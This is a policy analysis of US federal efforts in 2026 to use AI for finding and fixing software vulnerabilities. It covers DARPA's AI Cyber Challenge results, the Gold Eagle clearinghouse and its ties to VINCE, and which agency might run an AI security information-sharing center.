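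The Energy Department runs related projects under a separate program called AI-FORTS. *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, from the Department of Energy, lists utilities among the partners that help to "pilot and scale intelligent defenses". The department's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a project with Sandia National Laboratories that uses large language models and is meant to help utility operators detect a cyber threat and locate its source. In April, the department announced that it had also opened a testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for AI models that support grid operations and planning (Department of Energy, 2026). These projects partly overlap with the canceled pilot, mainly in detecting threats. It is less clear whether anyone has taken up automatic patching for utilities.

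### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it. Teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help in the kind of open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final.

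Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*, based on the organizers' records and the finalists' code. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they are frank about what went wrong.

For the final, the organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real programs. They wrote most by hand, modeling them on old flaws, so that an AI model could not reproduce the answers from its training data. In some tasks a system had to search an entire program, as a maintainer might before a release, and in others it looked for flaws in a newly proposed change. To prove that a vulnerability existed, the system had to produce an input that triggered it, such as a file that made the program crash. It could then submit a patch, which had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

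A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a vulnerability up to two, and both lost half their value over the time allowed. Systems also earned points for judging whether warnings from other security tools were correct and for linking each patch to the right vulnerability. The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for AI models.

The results improved a lot in the year between the semifinal and the final. The table combines semifinal figures from DARPA (2024) with figures for the final from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

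| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |

Lower percentages for the final also circulate because DARPA's announcement slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, listed 70 planted vulnerabilities, a number DARPA later corrected to 63. The corrected page still describes 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that teams patched, but the 43 they patched are 68% of all those planted and 80% of the 54 they found. These figures combine the results of seven systems, so anyone running just one should expect lower numbers.

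Teams found 18 real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them, according to DARPA. The maintainers of one program found and patched one of the 18 at about the same time as the competitors. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched. Their counts may be higher because checking continued after the announcement.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the systems look too cheap, because a bounty normally pays for one new flaw, while the slides show that a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a set of linked findings. Teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies about 2,400 successful tasks,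 far more than the number of distinct vulnerabilities. Many were presumably duplicates. Dividing the total by the 43 planted vulnerabilities that teams patched gives about $8,300 each. That is too high for a single system, since seven teams were doing the same work in parallel, but it is a more useful caution for a small organization than $152.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted vulnerabilities were to find and fix. An ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes, found 34 of the 63. They also gave two fairly simple AI coding agents a working proof of each vulnerability, and one agent correctly patched 31 while the other patched 33. So about half of the problems did not need an advanced system. But the finalists found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that advantage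 to language models. A model can read the code, work out that a program expects a particular kind of PDF, and write one that reaches the flaw, which random changes to a file rarely do.

Reliability mattered as much as skill in the final. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta won 393 points to 219 largely because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

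Most worryingly, many of the patches were wrong. Among the simple agents' patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. One produced the wrong colors at the edges of images, and another introduced a memory leak, which can gradually slow a computer down. Among the finalists, about 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, while two other teams had fewer than a third right. One team had no incorrect patches, though Zhang and colleagues attributed this partly to strict filtering and to which flaws it happened to patch. In a medical device, a patch that quietly changes what the software does may be more dangerous than the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

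After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of that money, Cybersecurity Dive reported in May.

Models have since improved so much that these results are mostly of historical interest. CISA's pilot used products from 2023, and the simple agents in the analysis of DARPA's final ran on a model from February 2025. By July 2026, CISA was running Anthropic's Mythos model on the source code of federal software and had found multiple vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report relayed in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026). Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, which came third in DARPA's final, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI could do in hours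 a security assessment that used to take several people six months, often with better results. Theori sells such a system, so it has a reason to be enthusiastic. Still, CISA's 2024 warning that analysts might gain almost nothing from AI tools is out of date for the best models.

### Getting the tools to operators who lack staff

The earlier tests produced more evidence about finding vulnerabilities than about fixing them. CISA tested AI's ability to find them on federal networks, and DARPA tested it on open-source code. Later work on real software confirmed that the systems could find vulnerabilities outside a competition. DARPA also tested whether a system could write a patch, but that is only part of fixing a vulnerability. None of these tests tried to get the tools to operators who lack security staff. The canceled energy pilot might have done so, depending on which companies the Energy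 Department invited.

Some of the tools took CISA's analysts a long time to learn, even though they work on security full time. In DARPA's final, specialists built the systems and ran them on large groups of cloud computers, for up to hundreds of dollars per task. Zhang and colleagues noted that small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine. The finalists' code is free, but a rural hospital would need someone to install it, keep it running and judge its patches.

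Experience since the competition suggests that free tools and introductions are not enough. DARPA has briefed industry groups and put finalists in touch with infrastructure operators, but by May 2026 Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators, Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission. Getting permission would probably still be a problem if a federal center offered the same tools.

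Price could also keep small operators from using the leading commercial models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a model without realizing it and get little useful information. Trail of Bits offers a free alternative, so Brunson is not neutral, but few local utilities could risk that much on a search that might find little of use.

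The most promising case is a partnership between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. The company had to build a new system because manufacturers typically ship device software as machine code, which AI has more trouble reading than source code. Trail of Bits says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities by working with healthcare providers and their suppliers. When a manufacturer fixes a device, every hospital that uses it can benefit without running an AI model. A center might therefore help small operators more by giving the tools to their suppliers than to the operators themselves, though hospitals would still have to install the patches.

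The government has promised wider access without testing how to provide it. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs Homeland Security, through CISA, to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools. Where appropriate, these include "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets through a classified process. S&P Global reported in July that the intended users include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also described a program, funded by the Energy Department and run by the American Public Power Association, that helps public power utilities assess their security. This is sensible preparation, because a utility can't protect equipment it has lost track of, but it doesn't test whether AI would help.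 The Center for Internet Security's new pilot with OpenAI comes closer to testing that.

A proper test would follow the work past the point where DARPA stopped scoring. Suppose a town's water utility has one IT employee, and a model finds forty vulnerabilities in the software that controls its pumps. The employee can't rewrite the software, which belongs to the manufacturer, and has no spare pump for testing a patch. Someone has to tell the manufacturer, decide which flaws are urgent, and choose a time when the pumps can safely stop. The test would measure how many of the vulnerabilities were gone six months later, how many hours the employee spent on them, and whether the water kept running.

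## What does the Gold Eagle clearinghouse do?

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities found by AI tools, checks and ranks them, and tries to get them fixed. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, an order that also promised small infrastructure operators better access to security tools. The Treasury Department manages it with help from CISA and the Defense Department. Gold Eagle is the closest thing the government has built to the AI-ISAC, but it handles software flaws rather than warnings about attackers.

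### The duties in section 2(d)

The White House's June 2 order defines the clearinghouse's whole mandate in one sentence. The clearinghouse must coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, discover and validate them, coordinate and prioritize fixes, and distribute patches.

Scanning means searching code or a network for flaws, increasingly with an AI model. Suppose five banks use the same free file-compression program. Each could pay for a model to search it, and all five might find the same flaw. A clearinghouse that knew their plans could suggest that four of them search something else. A senior White House official gave roughly this reason at the launch, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But DARPA's total came from seven systems combined, so a clearinghouse that sent only one searcher to each program would probably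 miss some flaws.

Besides receiving reports of vulnerabilities, the clearinghouse must look for them itself. Officials said it would use commercial models for this, including Anthropic's Mythos. The clearinghouse then has to prove that each flaw is real, as the teams in DARPA's competition did.

The clearinghouse can only advise on fixing vulnerabilities. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and nothing in the order lets Treasury compel a software maker to write a patch, so a maker may still give an urgent report low priority.

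Patches are hard to distribute safely because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working exploit within minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. A clearinghouse that sends patches to some customers well before others may therefore leave those who receive them later worse off than before.

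Trump's order gave Treasury 30 days to set all this up and provided no new money for it. The order also directed the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programs could support developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and told the federal personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. The expanded hiring route might eventually supply some staff, but neither provision pays for analysts at the clearinghouse.

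### The July launch

Gold Eagle opened on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities from several industries and to coordinate the checking of scans. It was relying on the government's existing authorities and resources.

On a call with reporters, the senior official said that in July the clearinghouse was taking in reports and validating them, but its administrators were still creating a system to pass the vulnerabilities, without leaks, to the people who needed them. The official also described a team of engineers from industry and government that would sort, rank and fix the flaws.

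The administration gave no figures for reports, patches or engineers. It credited "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" without naming any. As of July 29, officials had not yet explained how companies could take part, what would protect the information they submitted or how the clearinghouse would set priorities, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

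Some of that information came later. CISA published a fact sheet on August 14, and by September the Federal Transit Administration was urging transit agencies to read about the project. APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) gave a CISA email address for interested companies to write to. That is a reasonable way to start a voluntary program, but it suggests Gold Eagle was still recruiting participants two months after its launch.

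### How a report becomes a patch

The clearinghouse depends on an older system called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It worked largely by email until it introduced VINCE in 2020. VINCE is a private website where the person who found a flaw, the maker of the product and a coordinator can discuss a case. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, finders can stay anonymous by registering with an email address and username that don't identify them, but this limits their part in the discussion.

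Published accounts disagree about how Gold Eagle and VINCE are related. At the launch, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said a platform built with Carnegie Mellon's help would be the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse. CyberScoop identified this platform as VINCE, which it spelled "VINTS", and described it as new. K&L Gates instead described Gold Eagle as a separate platform that gathers AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE.

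CISA's fact sheet mostly supports K&L Gates. According to the summary in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle is software that adds to VINCE by taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE. People with an ordinary report can go straight to VINCE, and CISA's guidance tells them to "continue to use VINCE", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

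Some of the confusion arises because the White House uses the name "Gold Eagle" for the whole clearinghouse, while CISA uses it for the software. That doesn't explain why Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in AI-scale reporting and use AI to analyze and rank it. The institute helped build the intake platform, so Ruggiero may have been using "VINCE" for both systems.

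In a hypothetical case, a power company uses an AI model to examine a free software library that many programs use to open compressed files. The company discovers that a specially made file can take over the computer that opens it. Its security staff send Gold Eagle the file, the library's version number and a description of the flaw.

Gold Eagle's software compares the report with those it already has. A week earlier, a bank reported a crash in the same library, but its report involved a different file and described the problem differently, so comparing the wording would not show whether both reports describe the same flaw. A person or program has to work out whether one patch would stop both files. If so, the clearinghouse can combine the reports so that the library's volunteers don't have to read the second one.

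Next, an analyst or an automated system validates the flaw by opening the file in an isolated copy of the library and confirming that the attack works. The clearinghouse then ranks the flaw against the others in the queue. The CERT Coordination Center and CISA already share a ranking method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts flaws by urgency instead of scoring them numerically.

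The report then becomes a case in VINCE, and a coordinator contacts the volunteers who maintain the library. The volunteers write and test a patch. The patch protects nobody until companies that built the library into their own products update those products and their customers install the updates. The clearinghouse could help by telling all of them at once if it knows who they are, but identifying them was the difficulty with Log4j.

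### Why a university center held the data

The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research and development center, which means it works for the government, must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and generally may not compete with private companies. In return, it gets access to sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not see. K&L Gates argued that officials deliberately chose a structure that companies could trust with their secrets.

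That is plausible, although CISA already used VINCE for its disclosure program, and building on it was probably also the fastest way to meet a 30-day deadline. One advantage of the arrangement is that the institute doesn't sell security products, so a software maker doesn't have to worry that a competitor is reading about flaws in its products. Another is that software makers and researchers already had decades of experience with the CERT Coordination Center.

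The institute's independence is limited, however, because it must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department. K&L Gates warned that this could conflict with companies' expectations of confidentiality. The Defense Department includes the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so a company could reasonably ask who there may read its report. K&L Gates also questioned how Treasury could assign work to another department's center, since such centers may work for other agencies only under limited conditions.

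On September 17, CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT, a new system that it sponsors, hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). It planned to move active cases over the following weeks and leave closed ones on the old system. CISA hasn't publicly explained how this affects Gold Eagle. But it now wants all vulnerability submissions to go through VINCE-NT, so the cases that Gold Eagle opens presumably end up there too.

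CISA gains better integration with its internal tools and publishes advisories with more automation, according to Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*. It also simplified the reporting form and improved the tools for sorting cases by urgency. Companies lose Carnegie Mellon University as an independent custodian for new cases, only two months after the White House presented the university's role as part of the design. CISA also has to run the system without Lindsey Cerkovnik, one of its most experienced people. She led its vulnerability response and was leaving after nearly six years, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

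### A queue with invented numbers

Nobody outside the government knows how many reports Gold Eagle receives or how many people check them, so the figures below are invented. They show how quickly a small shortage of staff becomes a large backlog.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week and 60% are duplicates, which leaves 400 separate reports. If ten analysts can each validate 30 a week, they finish 300 and the other 100 stay in the queue. After a year the queue holds 5,200 reports, and a team working in order of arrival would take more than 17 weeks to reach a new one.

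| Invented case | Separate reports per week | Validated per week | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes the duplicates | 400 | 300 | 5,200 |
| Analysts remove duplicates by hand, at five minutes per report | 400 | about 240 | about 8,300 |
| Twice as many reports, same staff | 800 | 300 | 26,000 |
| Twice as many reports, each analyst validates 80 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

Removing duplicates automatically saves work, because sorting 1,000 reports by hand would occupy about two of the ten analysts full time, but it does not clear the queue. To do that, the clearinghouse would need either four more analysts or enough automation to raise each analyst's output from 30 reports a week to 40, for example by running the attack file and preparing the evidence before a person looks at the report. If the number of reports doubled, it would need 27 analysts in total or 80 reports a week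 from each of the current ten, so hiring alone would soon become impractical.

Good ranking doesn't shorten a backlog, but it makes the backlog less dangerous. Suppose 20 of the 400 reports each week are urgent. If the analysts choose reports at random, they miss about five urgent ones a week. If software reliably ranks the urgent ones first, the analysts read all 20, and only minor flaws are left in the queue.

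Wrongly merging reports of two different flaws can do more harm than missing a duplicate. A missed duplicate wastes an hour or so of an analyst's time, but after a wrong merge the second flaw may disappear without anyone noticing. If the software wrongly merged 1% of the 400 separate reports, four would be lost each week, or about 200 a year. The software should therefore leave doubtful matches to a person, so it will save less labor than promised.

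Clearing this queue would also create another one at the software makers. For example, Katie Moussouris, the founder of the consulting company Luta Security, wrote in its *Gold Eagle* that makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or about 6%. She added that Anthropic had not kept its public tally up to date, so the true share may have been higher. Even so, validating flaws faster would do little to help the other makers if most of them fix so few.

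### How useful do experts expect it to be?

Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, thinks the clearinghouse could be valuable "if it is executed well". Volunteers who maintain free software are getting more AI-generated reports than they can handle, and they would benefit if someone else checked the reports, removed the duplicates and sent the resulting fixes to everyone affected.

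But Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts to run a program of this size. Without more analysts, the publication noted, reports could wait for weeks or months. In the invented queue, a shortage of only four analysts causes a wait that long. Ruggiero had said that automation and AI would analyze reports before they reached the center's staff, which addresses the concern only if the software raises the analysts' output enough. Neither Ruggiero's description nor CISA's fact sheet, as the press reported them, included figures on how much it would.

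Moussouris expects less from coordinated scanning because it works only for "the people inside the tent". A researcher in another country can scan any program and write directly to its maintainer, whatever Treasury has arranged. A more realistic goal is for federal agencies to stop duplicating each other's scans. The banks in the earlier example could save money the same way if they joined, but the maintainers would still receive reports from everyone else.

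A shared store of unpatched vulnerabilities would also attract attackers, who could break into one system instead of a thousand companies. Moussouris pointed to CISA itself as a case of poor security practice, because its access keys for Amazon's cloud service had sat in a public code repository for six months. That lapse became more relevant when CISA took over the hosting in September. CISA said VINCE-NT had more secure tools for messages and files, but it did not answer SC Media's request for details before French's article appeared. The risk also depends on how quickly flaws leave the store. A thief who copied the queue from the example after a year would get 5,200 unvalidated reports, many of them probably about real flaws.

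Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thinks concern about validation is "probably a bit outdated" because organizations using Mythos and similar models have learned to separate real flaws from invented ones before reporting them. Moussouris pointed out in July that Anthropic still had people check its findings. Both can be right, since a report with a working proof still needs checking but takes less time. If Lorenc is right, each analyst will get through more reports without any help from Gold Eagle, and more of those reports will be real, so even more work will pass to the software makers.

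Lorenc thinks the government would do better to tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. This advice would depend more on the government's intelligence than on another database. Federal agencies know, for example, which industries foreign spies and criminal groups are currently targeting, which a software company doesn't, and could use this to tell developers which patches to write first. An operator that can't patch a custom-built control system could get advice on protecting it another way, such as disconnecting it from the internet. The clearinghouse could also publicize patches that users have written for old versions of free software that the original developers no longer support.

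Moussouris would probably add that such advice has to leave room for local judgment. CISA has told civilian federal agencies to rank security updates by risk, using four criteria. By Moussouris's count, at least two depend on the particular organization, so no single central list can put updates in the right order for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August. The clearinghouse can help by ranking flaws according to how easily attackers can use them, but the hospital still has to decide which machines it can take out of service.

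Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse and suggested putting more resources into existing structures. CISA says the growing number of AI-discovered flaws requires tools beyond VINCE. It also said that Gold Eagle would supplement the work of companies and volunteers, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The fact sheet weakens part of Ringler's objection, because software that screens reports for VINCE adds to an existing structure. But it doesn't explain why the government needed a new body under Treasury to add that software, and several experts also dispute Treasury's leading role.

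### Lightwell, Akrites and Athena

Companies and nonprofits had already set up their own coordination projects when Gold Eagle opened. According to Moussouris, the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates the disclosure of flaws, Chainguard's Athena organizes findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of the three.

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, concluded that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government had no reason to step in. But he still wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with companies. Lorenc hoped that the projects and the clearinghouse would work together and expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Chainguard runs one of the projects and Corridor sells security services, so both executives have a stake in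 whether the government offers a free alternative.

Until somebody draws that flowchart, the projects may add to the duplicates they are supposed to remove. The power company with the compression flaw could write to the library's maintainers, to Akrites and to Gold Eagle, and each might open a case. The maintainers would have three conversations about one flaw and possibly three dates for making it public. K&L Gates raised the same problem for companies that run their own disclosure programs. These companies may have promised a researcher a date that conflicts with the clearinghouse's schedule.

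The private projects can do most of the technical work without the government. But they are less able to learn from classified intelligence that attackers have started using a particular flaw, and a utility that can't pay may not get fixes that are sold as a product. Gold Eagle would therefore be most useful if it left routine cases to the projects and concentrated on flaws that need a national response. Lorenc likewise expected people to use it when they knew something needed national coordination, not as the first place to report.

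### Results by December 2026

As of early December 2026, Treasury and CISA do not appear to have published any results from Gold Eagle, such as the number of reports it has received, duplicates it has removed or patches that followed. Officials' descriptions of unprecedented speed and scale are therefore still claims about what the clearinghouse is meant to do.

Moussouris had urged the government to record three things before the clearinghouse started: the rate of repairs, the time each patch takes and how often old flaws return. Without a baseline, she said, "nobody will ever know if this helped." CISA could still establish one from its old cases, which remain on the original VINCE system from 2020, and VINCE-NT produces better statistics on new cases. CISA could publish the median time from report to patch for old and new cases without revealing any particular flaw. The comparison would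 need some care because AI has changed the number and kind of flaws that people report.

### Gold Eagle is not the AI-ISAC

Gold Eagle differs in most respects from the center in the AI Action Plan, although the press sometimes made the two sound alike by describing Gold Eagle as a way to share information about AI threats.

| | Gold Eagle | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find, check and rank software vulnerabilities, and coordinate fixes | Share warnings about AI security threats |
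| Leader | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Department of Homeland Security, under the 2025 plan |
| Information handled | Vulnerabilities that AI tools discover, and patches for them | "AI-security threat information and intelligence", not defined further |
| Members | Voluntary participants; the government named none at the launch | Undecided |
| Legal basis | Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 | A recommendation in the AI Action Plan |

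Neither Gold Eagle nor the AI-ISAC has a law of its own, although officials said at Gold Eagle's launch that it depends on the 2015 information-sharing law. Gold Eagle does have a direct order with a deadline, which may explain why it opened within six weeks while the AI-ISAC stalled at the draft memo stage.

A new AI-ISAC would have less to do now that companies can report AI-discovered flaws to Gold Eagle. But much of the original gap remains. The clearinghouse's published process ends when the software's maker releases a patch, and a patch would not be enough for the hospital with the poisoned model.

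## Which agency could run such a center?

The AI Action Plan assigned the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, and the June 2026 order assigned the vulnerability clearinghouse to the Treasury. Either department could run a lasting center, as could the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director or a nonprofit run by its members, like most ISACs.

The agency that runs the center needs legal authority to do so and staff who can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. Companies have to trust the agency enough to report problems voluntarily, and it should have no other duty that would tempt it to use those reports against them. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

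| Candidate | Legal mandate | Technical staff | Trust of industry | Conflicting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Strong, from Congress | Experienced, but a third have left | Long relationships, weaker since 2025 | Few |
| Treasury | An executive order, plus its role in banking | Few outside finance | High among banks, low among security researchers | Sanctions and bank supervision |
| NSA | Military and intelligence systems | Probably the best in government | Good among defense contractors, doubtful elsewhere | Uses flaws to spy |
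| National Cyber Director | Coordination and advice | A small policy office | Mixed | Few, but close to politics |
| Member-run nonprofit | None from Congress | Depends on dues | High among members | Members compete with each other |

### CISA has the mandate and too few people

Congress created CISA in 2018 and made it the main civilian point of contact through which federal agencies and companies exchange warnings about cyber threats. Security executive Alex Stamos objects to Gold Eagle in large part because, he says, Congress had already assigned CISA the work of raising awareness of vulnerabilities. He told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's no reason to recreate any of this" and that the government should return to that system.

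CISA has few duties that would discourage companies from working with it. It does not police them, though it is becoming slightly more like a regulator because it has been writing a rule that will require infrastructure operators to report serious incidents.

CISA's main weakness is a shortage of people. It lost roughly a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,000 people. Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting as much as $707 million and another 766 jobs. At about the same time, the acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles, which would replace about 30% of those who left.

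The losses included specialists an AI center would need. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and by May 2026 the agency had not appointed a successor. In September, acting director Nick Andersen was looking for infrastructure experts with broad knowledge because resources were limited. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Hiring generalists is sensible for a small agency that has to help with everything from pipelines to hospitals, but they probably couldn't tell whether someone had poisoned a hospital's AI document summarizer.

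An industry source told Axios that many of CISA's remaining employees were experienced, but that after the cuts companies found it harder to know whom to trust with threat intelligence. Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts, so restoring staff numbers would not address every criticism.

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Plankey withdraws nomination to lead CISA* (2026) reports that his first nominee, Sean Plankey, concluded after 13 months that the Senate would not confirm him and withdrew in April 2026. Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. On November 9, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir.

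At a hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised senators a "gap analysis" of the damage from the cuts but did not commit to seeking a bigger budget, saying, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). LoSapio also denied that the Capitol came under attack on January 6, 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, which can delay a vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). If the Senate adjourns without confirming LoSapio, Trump will have to resubmit the nomination in January to a chamber that Democrats control. Some people in the industry also questioned LoSapio's plans for the agency and wondered whether Andersen would stay (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Some in cyber industry have qualms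 about Trump’s latest CISA nominee*).

Much of this trouble comes from CISA's work on elections. The agency helped rebut Trump's claims that the 2020 vote was rigged, and Republicans accused it of singling out conservatives in its work against online disinformation. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who called the election secure, rather than with protecting chemical plants or dams. A new AI center inside CISA would therefore depend on a president who dislikes the agency.

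In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Mythos, could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CISA was not among the first agencies to get access. An industry source told Axios that CISA was "at the table, not in the game" while the White House worked out its response. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it normally would.

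Andersen insisted that the agency was ready. At a conference after Trump signed the June order, he said that anyone who searched the text for CISA's name would "see us all over that executive order", Cybersecurity Dive reported. He promised that federal agencies would get access to an AI platform within days, and said CISA would soon issue binding directives on managing vulnerabilities. By July the agency was also running Mythos on federal source code. This is progress, but running a center for thousands of outside companies takes more people than using a model on government software. The order gives CISA a lot of work without adding staff to do it.

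### Treasury has the banks' trust

The usual explanation for choosing Treasury is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. They knew early what the model could do, and they already dealt with Treasury. JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was concerned about the speed of the government's response and the need to coordinate with companies, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross* (2026).

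Bessent's contacts extend beyond finance. In June, Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him, although Treasury does not directly oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* cites a source who said companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". An executive facing a national emergency would want a contact who can reach the president, which Bessent can do more easily than CISA's acting director.

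That trust may not outlast Bessent, and it is weakest among the people who find and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who warned about Gold Eagle's staffing, said researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center and had working relationships with CISA. "Treasury has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships," Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI.

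Treasury can borrow some of that expertise from CISA, which helps it run the clearinghouse. Treasury's other duties are a bigger obstacle. It enforces financial sanctions, and a company that pays a ransom to a sanctioned group can face a penalty. A hospital that had paid criminals to unlock its records might hesitate to tell Treasury about the attack, even if a separate office collected the report. Treasury also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. FS-ISAC, the banks' own center, keeps financial regulators out of its channels for much the same reason that the hospital might hesitate.

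Separating the clearinghouse from the enforcement offices would help. The electricity industry's center is separated in this way within an organization that penalizes power companies, and it has attracted many members. But those members know the rules that keep the two sides apart, and Treasury would need to publish similar rules before a cautious lawyer would rely on them.

### Bessent, Cairncross and the White House cyber office

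Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 because no department consistently took responsibility for cyber policy. President George W. Bush had appointed a White House coordinator and President Obama kept the post, but the first Trump administration abolished it in 2018. The new office is harder to abolish because it is established in law.

In principle, the office is a natural choice to settle who does what, but it has few powers of its own. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) revisits an argument by two former cyber policy officials that a director's influence therefore depends on the president's confidence. Sean Cairncross, the director since August 2025, seems to have that confidence. A former national security official told Politico that top White House priorities go through the office because chief of staff Susie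 Wiles trusts Cairncross.

Cairncross has less technical experience. He was chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and ran a foreign aid agency, and he told senators at his confirmation hearing that he lacked a technical background in cyber. Chris Inglis, a cybersecurity veteran and the first national cyber director, still endorsed him.

In May 2026, four current officials and five industry representatives told Politico that they feared Cairncross was not moving urgently enough and lacked the expertise to lead on AI. Before one White House meeting, some companies received a list of questions that included "What is the most effective role for the government?" At some meetings, Cairncross gave a short introduction and left. Other agencies resisted his office's first draft of the AI security order so strongly that officials effectively discarded it. The critics were anonymous,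 and some may have been protecting their own departments' authority. The White House said Cairncross was doing "excellent work".

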